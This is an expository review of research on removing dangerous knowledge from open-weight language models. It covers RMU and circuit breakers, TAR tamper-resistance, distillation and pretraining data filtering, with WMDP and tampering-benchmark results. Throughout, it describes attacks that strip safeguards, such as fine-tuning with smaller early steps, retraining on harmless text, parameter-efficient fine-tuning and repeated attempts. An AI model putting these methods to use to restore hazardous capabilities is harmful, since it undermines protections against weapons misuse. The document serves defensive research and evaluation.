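Someone who only asks questions may not notice the difference between a model that refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus and one that doesn't know how. The difference matters when someone fine-tunes the model. They only have to make the refusing model willing to answer, but they have to teach the ignorant one the subject, which requires finding the right material and training on enough of it. Anyone who can do that probably needs the model's help less.

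### Why refusal training leaves the knowledge in place

A language model picks up most of its knowledge during pretraining, when it learns to predict vast amounts of text. Refusal training comes later and, like other fine-tuning, changes the model less.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied how fine-tuning affects abilities a model already has, using small models whose inner workings they could trace. One model counted how often one letter appeared in a string, and they fine-tuned it to count a different letter. In some of the fine-tuning data, the two counts always differed by the same amount, so the model could get the right answer by counting the old letter and adding a constant.

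Fine-tuning usually left the old ability intact and added a small step on top, which the researchers called a "wrapper". The old ability came back when they removed a few weights or neurons, or when they trained the model for a few steps on the original kind of data. They found similar effects in language models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.

If refusal is a wrapper of this kind, fine-tuning can remove it and leave the knowledge intact. Counting letters is very different from biology, and these experiments don't prove that large models work the same way. But if they do, that would explain why people have found it so easy to remove refusals from open-weight models.

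### RMU

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows knowledge of a chosen subject. The forget domain is that subject, and the retain domain is everything the change is meant to leave intact.

Researchers still commonly compare new methods with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, and passes it to the next layer. RMU changes these vectors at one layer, using two quantities that training tries to make small:

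F = (1/n) Σ ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

R = (1/m) Σ ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

F is the forget loss and R is the retain loss. The symbols mean the following:

- t is a token. F adds up the n tokens of a text from the forget domain, and R adds up the m tokens of a harmless text.
- h(t) is the vector that the model in training produces for t at the chosen layer, and h₀(t) is the vector that an unchanged copy of the model produces.
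- u is a random vector of length one, which stays the same throughout training, and c is a number that sets how far to push in its direction.
- ‖…‖² is the squared length of a vector, so each term measures how far apart two vectors are.

Training averages both losses over many texts and adjusts the weights to reduce F + αR, where α sets how much the retain loss counts. F is small when dangerous text produces nearly the same large, meaningless vector regardless of topic, leaving later layers little usable information. R is small when harmless text produces the same vectors as it did before this training. RMU needs to change the weights of only three layers, the chosen one and the two before it.

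For biology, Li and colleagues took the forget texts from research papers. They took the harmless texts from Wikipedia, because training on harmless biology texts tended to restore the knowledge they were trying to remove. This probably helps removal, but it also means the retain loss doesn't specifically protect knowledge of ordinary biology.

### Circuit breaking

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, proposed a related method. RMU pushes activations towards a random direction, but circuit breaking only requires them to stop pointing where they used to. Its loss for each harmful text is:

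B = max(0, h·h₀ / (‖h‖ ‖h₀‖))

Here h and h₀ are the new and original activations. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal). Because of the maximum with zero, widening the angle past a right angle does not reduce this term further. A second term keeps activations on harmless text near the original, as in RMU. Training begins with all the emphasis on B and ends with the two terms counting equally. A practical advantage of this method is that nobody has to find a good value for c.

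Zou and colleagues developed a method to stop harmful answers even when a cleverly written prompt gets past a model's refusals. On Llama-3-8B, it cut the average success rate across a range of attacks from 38.1% to 3.8%, while barely changing a score for conversation quality. The attacks manipulated the model's input or internal activity, but none involved retraining its weights.

Retraining is much more damaging. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that circuit-broken models rapidly lost their protection when fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text. A user could therefore remove the protection by accident, just as fine-tuning can accidentally remove refusals.

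### Testing with harmless questions

Researchers need a way to measure whether a model has lost dangerous knowledge, but publishing questions and answers about building weapons would itself be dangerous. Li and colleagues therefore used proxy knowledge, which is harmless but stands in for the dangerous kind. Their benchmark, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), covers biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 multiple-choice questions.

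The questions cover topics that precede, relate to or form part of something dangerous. For example, they cover general methods of reconstructing viruses, but not a recipe for smallpox. At least two experts from different organizations checked each question. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge needed for an attack, but a high score is harder to interpret, since a model may be able to recall the facts without being able to combine them into a workable plan.

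Li and colleagues tested RMU on three models. MMLU, in the last column, is a widely used test of general knowledge.

| Model | Biology, before and after | Cybersecurity, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

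RMU brought all three models fairly close to the 25% that random guessing would score, while lowering their average general-knowledge scores by only one or two points. Despite the small average drop, Zephyr also lost its knowledge of introductory virology and basic computer security, which students and defenders need. Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry knowledge, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the harm to the model's other abilities.

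*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes another side effect. After unlearning, a model can give a worse answer to a harmless question just because the question contains words from the forget domain.

A model can do much better than chance on the benchmark's biology questions without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They made two stricter tests. The first keeps 868 questions, after discarding those that three other models could answer from the choices alone. The second uses 1,076 questions and has the model rate each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives.

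The 46% figure also makes RMU's scores look slightly odd, because a model that merely lacked the biology could still learn to favour long answers. Scores near 30% may mean that RMU disrupts how the model processes the whole question rather than removing its knowledge of biology.

### Hidden or gone?

Li and colleagues tested whether the knowledge was still there by training a simple classifier to find the right answers in the unlearned models' activations. It did only slightly better than chance. But this doesn't prove the knowledge was gone, because knowledge can remain in the weights without appearing in the activations. Fine-tuning is a stronger test, but if researchers fine-tune a model on a fact and the model then states it correctly, they may have taught it the fact again.

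Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way round this. They used facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. Their test works as follows:

1. Split the facts at random into two groups, T and V.
2. Apply unlearning to both groups.
3. Retrain the model on T only.
4. Ask it about V.

Retraining on T cannot teach the model the facts in V. So if the model can answer questions about V afterwards, those facts must already have been in the model, and retraining only made them accessible again.

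Deeb and Roger tried this mainly on Llama 3 8B, with 628 questions in T and 157 in V. They tested RMU and two other methods, one that trains the model to make the forget texts less likely and one that trains it on wrong answers. They adjusted each method so that accuracy on other subjects fell by no more than 5%. For facts learned in pretraining, the unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining was at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining, whichever method they used.

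The 88% recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge was recovered, because a model that knew nothing would get a quarter of four-choice questions right by guessing. If the original model scores 60%, 88% recovery means the unlearned model scores about 53%. It then has roughly four-fifths of the original's advantage over guessing, which is still most of the knowledge. Picking the longest answer can't explain the whole result either, because recovery was just as high on a set of questions about years, where the answers are all about the same length.

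Even when Deeb and Roger applied the unlearning method RMU so strongly that accuracy on other subjects dropped to 25%, retraining brought back much of the removed knowledge.

The methods appeared to work better at removing the birthdays of invented people, which the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. Recovery rates were below 35% for two of the three methods but stayed high for RMU. Facts added by fine-tuning may be easier to remove, so a method that passes a test on them may still fail to remove what a model learned in pretraining.

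The test is better at exposing hidden knowledge than at proving that knowledge was removed. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on T might not uncover V. The test also works better for separate facts than for skills such as programming, because practice on some problems helps with others.

### What later tests found

Later work has mostly confirmed that standard unlearning hides knowledge, and has shown that the knowledge can sometimes be recovered without retraining the model. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) tested models on reworded questions about facts they had supposedly forgotten. Among models unlearned with methods that train against particular texts, 77–87% still held the facts. Methods that edit the weights more directly made models forget the facts across different wordings, but also damaged other knowledge. The survey on cyber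 defence reports an experiment in which researchers altered a model's internal activity while it ran, without changing its weights. Accuracy on WMDP's biology questions returned to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning.

Retraining a model on harmless material can also restore knowledge that was removed. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) applied five unlearning methods, including RMU, to a small Llama model until it answered none of the target questions correctly. Further training on unrelated material brought back target knowledge in most of the unlearned models.

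Deliberate relearning is quick. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B that scored about 25% on WMDP's biology questions after RMU or circuit breaking. At four of the five training speeds tested, both models were back above 60% within about 40 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that 60 examples raised another unlearned model's accuracy from 26% to 63%, while a version hardened against retraining reached only 36%. Unlike Deeb and Roger's tests, these may partly reteach the material, but 60 examples are very few for learning a subject from scratch.

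*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why retraining a model on some of the facts it has unlearned also brings back the rest. A model's activations vary a lot in a few directions and only slightly in the many others. Standard unlearning mainly changes the few dominant directions, which many different texts share. Retraining on some of the facts reverses those changes, which restores the other facts too.

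Xiao and colleagues estimate that retraining reverses roughly 1 − exp(−kσ²T) of a change in a given direction, where σ² measures how much activations vary in that direction, T is the number of training steps and k is a constant. If kσ² is 1 for a dominant direction and 0.01 for a minor one, five steps reverse about 99% of the change in the first and 5% in the second. Their method, MCU, therefore removes the dominant directions when calculating the unlearning loss, so that training has to make its changes in the minor ones.

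They tested it with Deeb and Roger's design on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. The original model scored 57.6% on these questions and 65.1% on MMLU. In the table, MLP Breaking is a method related to circuit breaking, and it acts on one component of each layer. CIR is an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the weight updates.

| Method | After unlearning | After retraining on other facts | MMLU |
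|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 60.4% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

The last row shows a large improvement on what Deeb and Roger found, with almost no loss of general knowledge. Most of the gain comes from CIR, since MCU did little without it. However, the result covers only one form of retraining. When Deeb and Roger tested a different method designed to resist fine-tuning, they recovered the knowledge after searching more widely for settings that worked, and a determined attacker could do the same here.

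*Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) also describes a method that kept a removed fact from returning when the model was retrained on other facts, in an example where several older methods failed. But the example is a question about someone's birthday, and birthdays were the only kind of fact that Deeb and Roger's methods could sometimes remove.

### Training a fresh model on the unlearned one

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, suggest that removed knowledge is easy to restore because unlearning starts from weights that already contain it. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical and it behaved as if it had forgotten Korean. But when they retrained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model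 learned it much faster than the English-only one.

They also trained a third model, which started from random weights, to imitate the English-only one. It learned Korean about as slowly as the model that had never seen any. The two imitators behaved the same way before retraining, so the difference in how fast they learned Korean must have come from what was left in the first one's weights.

A developer doesn't normally have a model that was never trained on the dangerous material, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model as the teacher. They gave a fresh model the same texts and trained it to match the teacher's predictions, a process called distillation. The fresh model learned the abilities that showed in those predictions, but little of the knowledge that unlearning had only suppressed. It was much slower to relearn Korean than the teacher was, and in some cases nearly as slow as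 a model trained without Korean. The same approach worked for removing multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction, although it worked less well when the teacher had unlearned badly.

The language experiment used models with 100 million weights, about 8,000 times fewer than Meta's Muse Spark Open. The retraining attacks lasted at most 500 steps. With models this small, researchers can compare the result with a model that never learned the subject, but the experiment doesn't show how well full distillation would work on a large model.

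It is also expensive, because training a fresh model means repeating much of the original training. Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version that damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation:

new weights = (1 − a) × unlearned weights + a × b × random noise

The value of a sets how much the weights are damaged, from 0 (unchanged) to 1 (nothing of the original remains). More damage makes the model more resistant to relearning but takes more training to repair. At its strongest, this version matched the resistance of a model retrained without the unwanted material, using 60–80% of the computation.

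Lee and colleagues tried the less compute-intensive version on Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion weights, using WMDP. It slowed relearning in both biology and cybersecurity, but MMLU scores were 4.88% lower on average, and some other methods had a similar trade-off. They blame the short repair phase, which used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training. That is plausible, but confirming it would take a much larger training run.

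A developer that already planned to distil a large model into a smaller, cheaper one would face little extra cost, because it could make the large model unlearn the dangerous subject first. This would protect only the smaller model. A developer willing to pay for full retraining could instead filter the dangerous material out of the training data, but it would have to check all of that data. In the small-scale experiments, unlearning followed by distillation needed labels for only about 0.01% of the training data.

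## Training safeguards to withstand later fine-tuning

In an unlearning method such as RMU, the developer adjusts the model's weights until it does badly on dangerous questions. This training doesn't prepare the model for an attack, and the developer stops even if forty steps of fine-tuning would reverse the unlearning. Some researchers have therefore added simulated attacks to the training. They repeatedly fine-tune a copy of the model as an attacker would, measure how well the attack works, and adjust the original weights so that the same attack would work less well.

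### Self-destructing models

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, did this with a small language model. They did not try to make harmful uses impossible, because someone with enough data and computing power can always train a model from nothing. They tried to remove the head start that a published model gives an attacker, which they measured roughly like this:

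head start = best accuracy starting from the published model − best accuracy starting from random weights

The attacker has the same number of examples and makes the same effort to find good training settings whether or not they start from the published model. An ordinary model's pretraining gives the attacker a large head start. If the head start is zero or less, the attacker gains nothing by using the published model.

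Their algorithm uses meta-learning, which here means choosing weights based on how the model will perform after further training. The researchers tested it on short professional biographies. The model had to remain good at identifying each person's profession but become hard to fine-tune to identify their gender. The gender task represented a government's attempt to identify members of a minority. The researchers first replaced all the pronouns with "they", because otherwise even a model with random weights learned to identify gender from ten examples.

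An attacker who could try 50 combinations of settings and train for up to 1,000 steps did about as well as one starting from random weights. An older method that removes information without simulating any fine-tuning had no apparent effect. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning was enough to block the attack, so the protection seems to come from the simulation.

This was a very easy case because the model was tiny, the blocked task had only two possible answers, and the developer knew in advance which task to block and had data for it. Henderson and colleagues also left open whether people could still fine-tune a blocked model for a wide range of useful tasks. Such fine-tuning is a large part of the reason developers publish weights.

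### How TAR works

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to a modern chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They called their method Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR).

It begins with an ordinary unlearning step similar to RMU, but with a separate random vector for each token instead of one for all dangerous text. TAR then trains the model to make the following quantity small:

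a × (average of T(θ′) over simulated attacks) + b × R(θ)

- θ stands for the weights that the developer will publish, and θ′ for the weights after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned them.
- T is the tamper-resistance loss. It measures how the attacked model handles dangerous text, and is small if the model still has no idea which word comes next.
- R is the retain loss, measured on harmless text before any attack. It adds the model's ordinary prediction error to the squared distance between its activations and those it produced before this stage of training.
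- a and b set how much each part counts. For biology, the researchers used 4 and 1.

T is the negative of the entropy of the model's predictions, where entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability across the possible next words. If there were only four possible next words, a model that gave each a 25% chance would have an entropy of 1.39, the maximum, while one that gave a single word 97% and the others 1% each would have about 0.17.

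Henderson and colleagues had instead tried to make the attacker's prediction error as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this on the larger model, the error rose sharply during the attacker's first few steps and then fell again, which only briefly delayed the attack. When they used entropy instead, the simulated attack eventually failed at every step.

One round of training goes as follows:

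1. The developer copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy on dangerous text for 64 steps.
2. At intervals along the way, the developer measures T on a separate batch of dangerous text, and computes which changes to the copy's weights would reduce it.
3. The developer measures R on harmless text using the original weights, and computes which changes would reduce that.
4. The developer discards the copy, adds the two sets of changes together in the proportions a and b, and applies a small amount of the total to the original weights.

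The changes in step 2 are approximate because the developer computes them for the copy and then applies them to the original. An exact calculation would have to trace how every original weight affected all 64 steps, which is impractical for a model with eight billion weights. The researchers repeated the round 750 times, varying the data in the simulated attacks.

### Results and side effects

Tamirisa and colleagues then attacked the finished models with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives accuracy on WMDP before the attacks and average accuracy after them. Guessing would score 25%. The last column shows general knowledge, measured by MMLU without the subjects related to the one removed.

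| Subject | No defence | RMU, before and after attacks | TAR, before and after attacks | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2% → 64.9% | 28.1% → 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5% → 46.0% | 28.4% → 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% → 42.2% | 23.6% → 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

On average, TAR held up far better than RMU, though it lowered general-knowledge accuracy by about 11 percentage points. But an attacker would keep the model from the most successful attack, and TAR failed completely against some attacks. In biology, 18 of the 26 attacks left accuracy at 30% or lower, but six raised it above 50%, and the most successful reached 68%, almost as high as with no defence.

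TAR was less effective at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. TAR also lowered a score for conversation quality from 8.1 to 6.3.

People could still fine-tune a TAR model for an unrelated purpose. Training on economics texts raised accuracy in economics from 59.7% to 64.7%, while accuracy on the biology part of WMDP rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. However, when TAR resists an attack, the model also becomes bad at everything else. This doesn't harm the developer if the person fine-tuning is an attacker, but a hospital whose training data happened to include some of the blocked biology could ruin its model without knowing why.

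### The re-evaluation

The first version of the paper, by Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), claimed that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps" of fine-tuning, and described attacks of up to 5,000 steps. Other researchers then tested the method, and the later published version says "hundreds" instead of "thousands".

Henderson, who had led the work on self-destructing models, joined Qi, Wei and colleagues on *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They repeated three of the original attacks on TAR's released biology model, using the original code. The first version of the TAR paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third raised accuracy to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, shuffling the training examples differently each time. The original results fell within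 the range they found, but the best run of every attack exceeded 60%.

They also worked out why the attacks had sometimes failed. The first few steps of fine-tuning changed the weights enormously, which probably damaged the model before it could learn anything. When they made the early steps smaller, a common precaution in ordinary training, the attack succeeded much more reliably.

Another test suggested that TAR had not removed the knowledge from the model. Fine-tuning on harmless texts, whose content TAR was supposed to preserve, largely restored accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. Qi and colleagues found the same weakness in another defence, RepNoise, where fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples restored much of the model's tendency to answer harmful questions. These results agree with what Deeb and Roger found for plain unlearning.

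Users could get around the safeguards in an earlier released version of the TAR model without fine-tuning it. The model scored about 25% on the standard biology test, but over 45% when the same questions were formatted as a chat. Its replacement fixed this but too readily treated harmless biology questions as dangerous.

Tamirisa and colleagues responded in an appendix to the published paper. They traced the chat problem to dangerous material in their supposedly harmless training data, then cleaned the data and retrained the models. They also found that a software library had been overriding their random settings, so the test attacks repeated data orderings used in training. After fixing this, they confirmed that results varied at 1,000 steps, but found that resistance was consistent for 500 steps in nearly all their attacks.

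This response is candid and explains why the claim became narrower, but it doesn't address the smaller early steps or the recovery from harmless text. Qi and colleagues ran those attacks for 1,000 steps, so their results don't directly refute the claim about 500. But a defence that depends on the attacker's first steps going wrong is unlikely to last long against someone who knows this.

### Why these defences erode

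TAR's training reduces the success of the attacks it simulates. Any protection against other attacks is a by-product, though sometimes a large one. For example, the simulated attacks last 64 steps, but the resistance often lasts several hundred. Simulating longer attacks extends the resistance further, but the developer has to run the extra steps in every round of training.

The protection is weaker against other kinds of fine-tuning. The 2024 version of the paper reported that TAR failed against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of weights, often newly added ones, and leaves the rest unchanged. The published version reports mixed results against it. This gap is serious because parameter-efficient fine-tuning needs less computing power than training all the weights, so an attacker with modest equipment would probably try it first.

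Developers can add an attack to the training once they know about it. Tamirisa and colleagues did this with an attack that fine-tuned first on harmless text and then on dangerous text. Average accuracy after that kind of attack fell from 58.7% to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%, so the change also helped against some of the others. But developers have to finish this training before they publish the weights, and attackers can then study the weights for as long as they like.

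Attackers can also try repeatedly, and they need only one success. If an attack works one time in five, someone who runs it ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

Longer fine-tuning weakens the defence because the knowledge is still in the weights. TAR sets the weights so that the knowledge is difficult to recover with the usual fine-tuning, but every step changes those weights, and after enough steps recovery may become easy again. Models that never learned the material don't have this problem, and O'Brien and colleagues found them more durable.

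Even a perfect safeguard would have a limit, because enough fine-tuning would teach the model the restricted subject. Qi and colleagues suggest that developers state what a safeguard is meant to withstand, as makers of safes do. A safe with a TL-15 rating has to resist an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A similar rating for a model might be "five hundred steps of ordinary fine-tuning", which would be useful if it held for every attack it covered.

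Such a rating would still leave out other forms of tampering. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people running a model themselves may not need to change its weights.

### Testing many models in the same way

Researchers have usually tested their own defences, and different teams have used different attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion weights. Eight were forms of fine-tuning, including two on harmless data, and the ninth altered the model's internal activity while it ran.

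For each model and each kind of tampering, the researchers tried 40 combinations of settings. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They then kept the most harmful result among those that lowered a general-knowledge score by no more than 10%. Without this condition, some models looked dangerous even though tampering had badly damaged their general abilities. One fell from 59% to 18% on the knowledge test, so its answers to harmful requests would presumably have been of little use.

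At least one attack raised each model's harmfulness score above 0.74. Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a published defence, including circuit breaking and TAR. Without a defence, that model's highest harmfulness score under attack was 0.88. TAR lowered this by 0.12, the clearest improvement among the five, but it also cut the model's knowledge score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. About 0.08 of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

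Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves, and none resisted the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. TAR reduced the average harmfulness after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. In preliminary tests, models with 32 and 70 billion weights were about as easy to tamper with as the smaller ones.

These tests don't show TAR at its strongest, because they measure refusals and TAR's best results are for hiding knowledge. Even so, they show that current defences can't be relied on to preserve refusals against a determined attacker.

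The defences did better against a weak attack, limited to 64 steps on data that was only 2% harmful. With settings tuned for this attack, a defence called Booster reduced one model's harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but another's only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full-strength attack, neither Booster nor a variant of TAR kept any model's harmfulness below 0.82. Defences of this kind may therefore help people who fine-tune a model on imperfect data avoid weakening its safeguards by accident.

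### Scoring the whole attack

A test that only looks at a model before and after an attack misses how long the defence lasted. One model might hold out for 400 steps and another for 50, and both might end up in the same state. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, therefore tested models every 100 steps during a 500-step attack and multiplied two numbers each time:

score at step t = Safety(t) × Capability(t)

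Safety is the share of WMDP biology questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The score at each step of the attack is safety multiplied by capability, and the overall result is the area under the curve of these scores. Multiplying at each step matters because a model could be safe but useless early in the attack and capable but dangerous later. Averaging safety and capability separately would make such a model look acceptable on both, even though it was never safe and useful at the same time.

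Suppose each model has three checkpoints, and we add up the scores instead of calculating an area. Model A's safeguard fails during the attack, while model B keeps its safeguard but has low capability throughout.

| Checkpoint | Model A: safety × capability | Model B: safety × capability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 |
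| Total | 0.90 | 0.63 |

Model A scores higher, even though the attacker ends up with a capable model that answers most of the dangerous questions. The score rewards a model for staying both safe and capable, and a large enough advantage in capability can make up for a failed safeguard. That is reasonable if model B was already this weak before the attack, since everyone who downloaded it would get a weak model. It is less reasonable if B became weak only because somebody fine-tuned it on dangerous text, because the loss then falls mainly on the attacker.

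TAR ranked last of eleven models with a score of 0.145, averaging 0.917 for safety and 0.144 for capability. The safety figure is suspiciously high. A model guessing at random among four answers would get 75% of them wrong, not 92%, so the TAR model probably often failed to give a usable answer. An undefended Llama model scored 0.316, a circuit-broken one 0.297, and one trained to withstand disturbances to its internal activity 0.321. With only 100 questions per test, the differences among these three may mean little.

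Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model with no special defence against tampering, had the top score, 0.358. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest this may be because its high-quality synthetic training data might contain little dangerous biology. They did not test that explanation, and a model can also score well by being good at everything else.

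## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model during training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model resists tampering better if its training data contained little about dangerous biology. They trained some language models on ordinary text and others on text with most of the material on dangerous biology removed. They then tried to teach the second group the removed material.

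Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its pretraining data. If this works, the model has no hidden knowledge for an attacker to recover. Several large developers say they filter their training data for harmful content, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

### A word list and a classifier

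The models were trained on 550 billion tokens of text, far too much for people to check, so the researchers built a filter with two stages. The first stage flags any document that contains at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms. To make the list, the researchers took papers that Li and colleagues had collected for the WMDP benchmark, used a language model to pick out terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing, and dropped the terms that occurred mostly in harmless biology papers.

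In a test that included web pages, the list caught 98% of the documents on the unwanted topics, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were about those topics. The list contains the names of dangerous virus groups, but also terms such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", which can also appear in harmless documents. The second stage therefore uses a classifier, a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, to identify the harmless documents among those flagged and return them to the training data.

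The strictest version of the filter skips the classifier and discards every document the list flags. This removed 8.42% of the documents from the main part of training and 9.36% from a shorter final phase that used more specialized text. Using both the list and the classifier throughout adds only 0.83% to the computing needed for training, because more than 90% of documents never reach the classifier.

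O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on several versions of the data. They tested the models on their two stricter sets of WMDP biology questions, where guessing would score about 25%.

| Filter in the main phase | Filter in the final phase | Hard-to-guess questions | Answers rated separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
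| List | List | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| List | List and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

All three filters brought the second biology score down to roughly chance, and general knowledge scores fell by less than two percentage points. The first biology score stayed about ten points above chance, perhaps because the models had other ways of guessing.

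The unfiltered model also had little knowledge of biology. The researchers stopped training it once it scored 50% on the ordinary WMDP questions, and used the rest of their computing budget on the filtered versions. A filter has less knowledge to keep out of a model like this than out of a leading one.

### Fine-tuning a model that never learned the subject

To attack the models, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on two passes through WMDP's collection of 24,453 biology papers, about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens in total. The filtered models resisted throughout, and the researchers put their resistance at more than ten times that of earlier defences added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged.

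However, a filtered model can still use knowledge in its prompt. The researchers had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and asked each question with and without the abstract. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, because it disrupts how a model processes text on the subject, wherever the text comes from. But when attackers fine-tuned a model and also gave it the abstract, no defence or combination of defences worked.

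O'Brien and colleagues point out that the model adds little for someone who can find the right passage, because that person could simply read it. This is fair when the answer is in one abstract, but less convincing when a task requires understanding and combining dozens of papers, which their questions did not test.

They also tried teaching the models false biology, expecting that a model with wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than an ignorant one. They had a language model rewrite the WMDP papers in two ways, one with errors that a layperson would not notice and one with drastic changes, and mixed these documents into the final phase of training. The models seemed to relearn the real material slightly more slowly, but the false documents had no convincing benefit over filtering alone and often raised biology scores. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models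 familiar enough with the subject to guess better. They also think the errors were too unconnected to form a coherent wrong belief.

### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole text, even if only one sentence in it is about the unwanted subject. A model can learn from passages that short. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from short phrases quoted in English documents. They therefore filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents.

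The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models, which had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, were too small to learn anything dangerous. They tried two methods of keeping medicine out while preserving biology, the field closest to it. For example, the filter might mark the last two words of the sentence "After the flood, doctors treated forty people for cholera".

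- **Loss masking** lets the model read the whole sentence, but training ignores how well it predicts "for cholera". Nothing pushes the model to produce those words, though it may learn something from seeing them.
- **Removal** also replaces the two words with a placeholder. The model never sees them, but has to make sense of a sentence with a hole in it.

Deciding which tokens to mark takes more than a list of words, because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security depending on context. Rathi and Radford labelled a sample of text by checking which tokens activated medical features inside an existing model, then trained a small classifier on these labels. The classifier's output differed from the labels on about 11% of tokens. When they deliberately added more errors, even a small increase made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing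 more text than necessary, but this somewhat weakens the model's other abilities.

For the largest model, Rathi and Radford report a compute slowdown of more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. They calculate it as follows:

slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model ÷ computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

An ordinary model would thus reach the filtered model's level in medicine after 1/7,000 of the training. This figure measures how little medicine the filtered model learned, not how much an attacker would have to spend to teach it.

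Slowdowns are large partly because models improve slowly as computing increases. A model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls roughly as a power of the computing used:

loss = k × computing^(−α)

Here k and α are constants. If filtering multiplies the loss by r, the slowdown is r^(1/α). With an illustrative α of 0.05, a 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to a 56% higher loss, and a 30-fold slowdown to a 19% higher loss.

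That is still a big difference. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and those trained with token filtering often answered health questions with fluent nonsense such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

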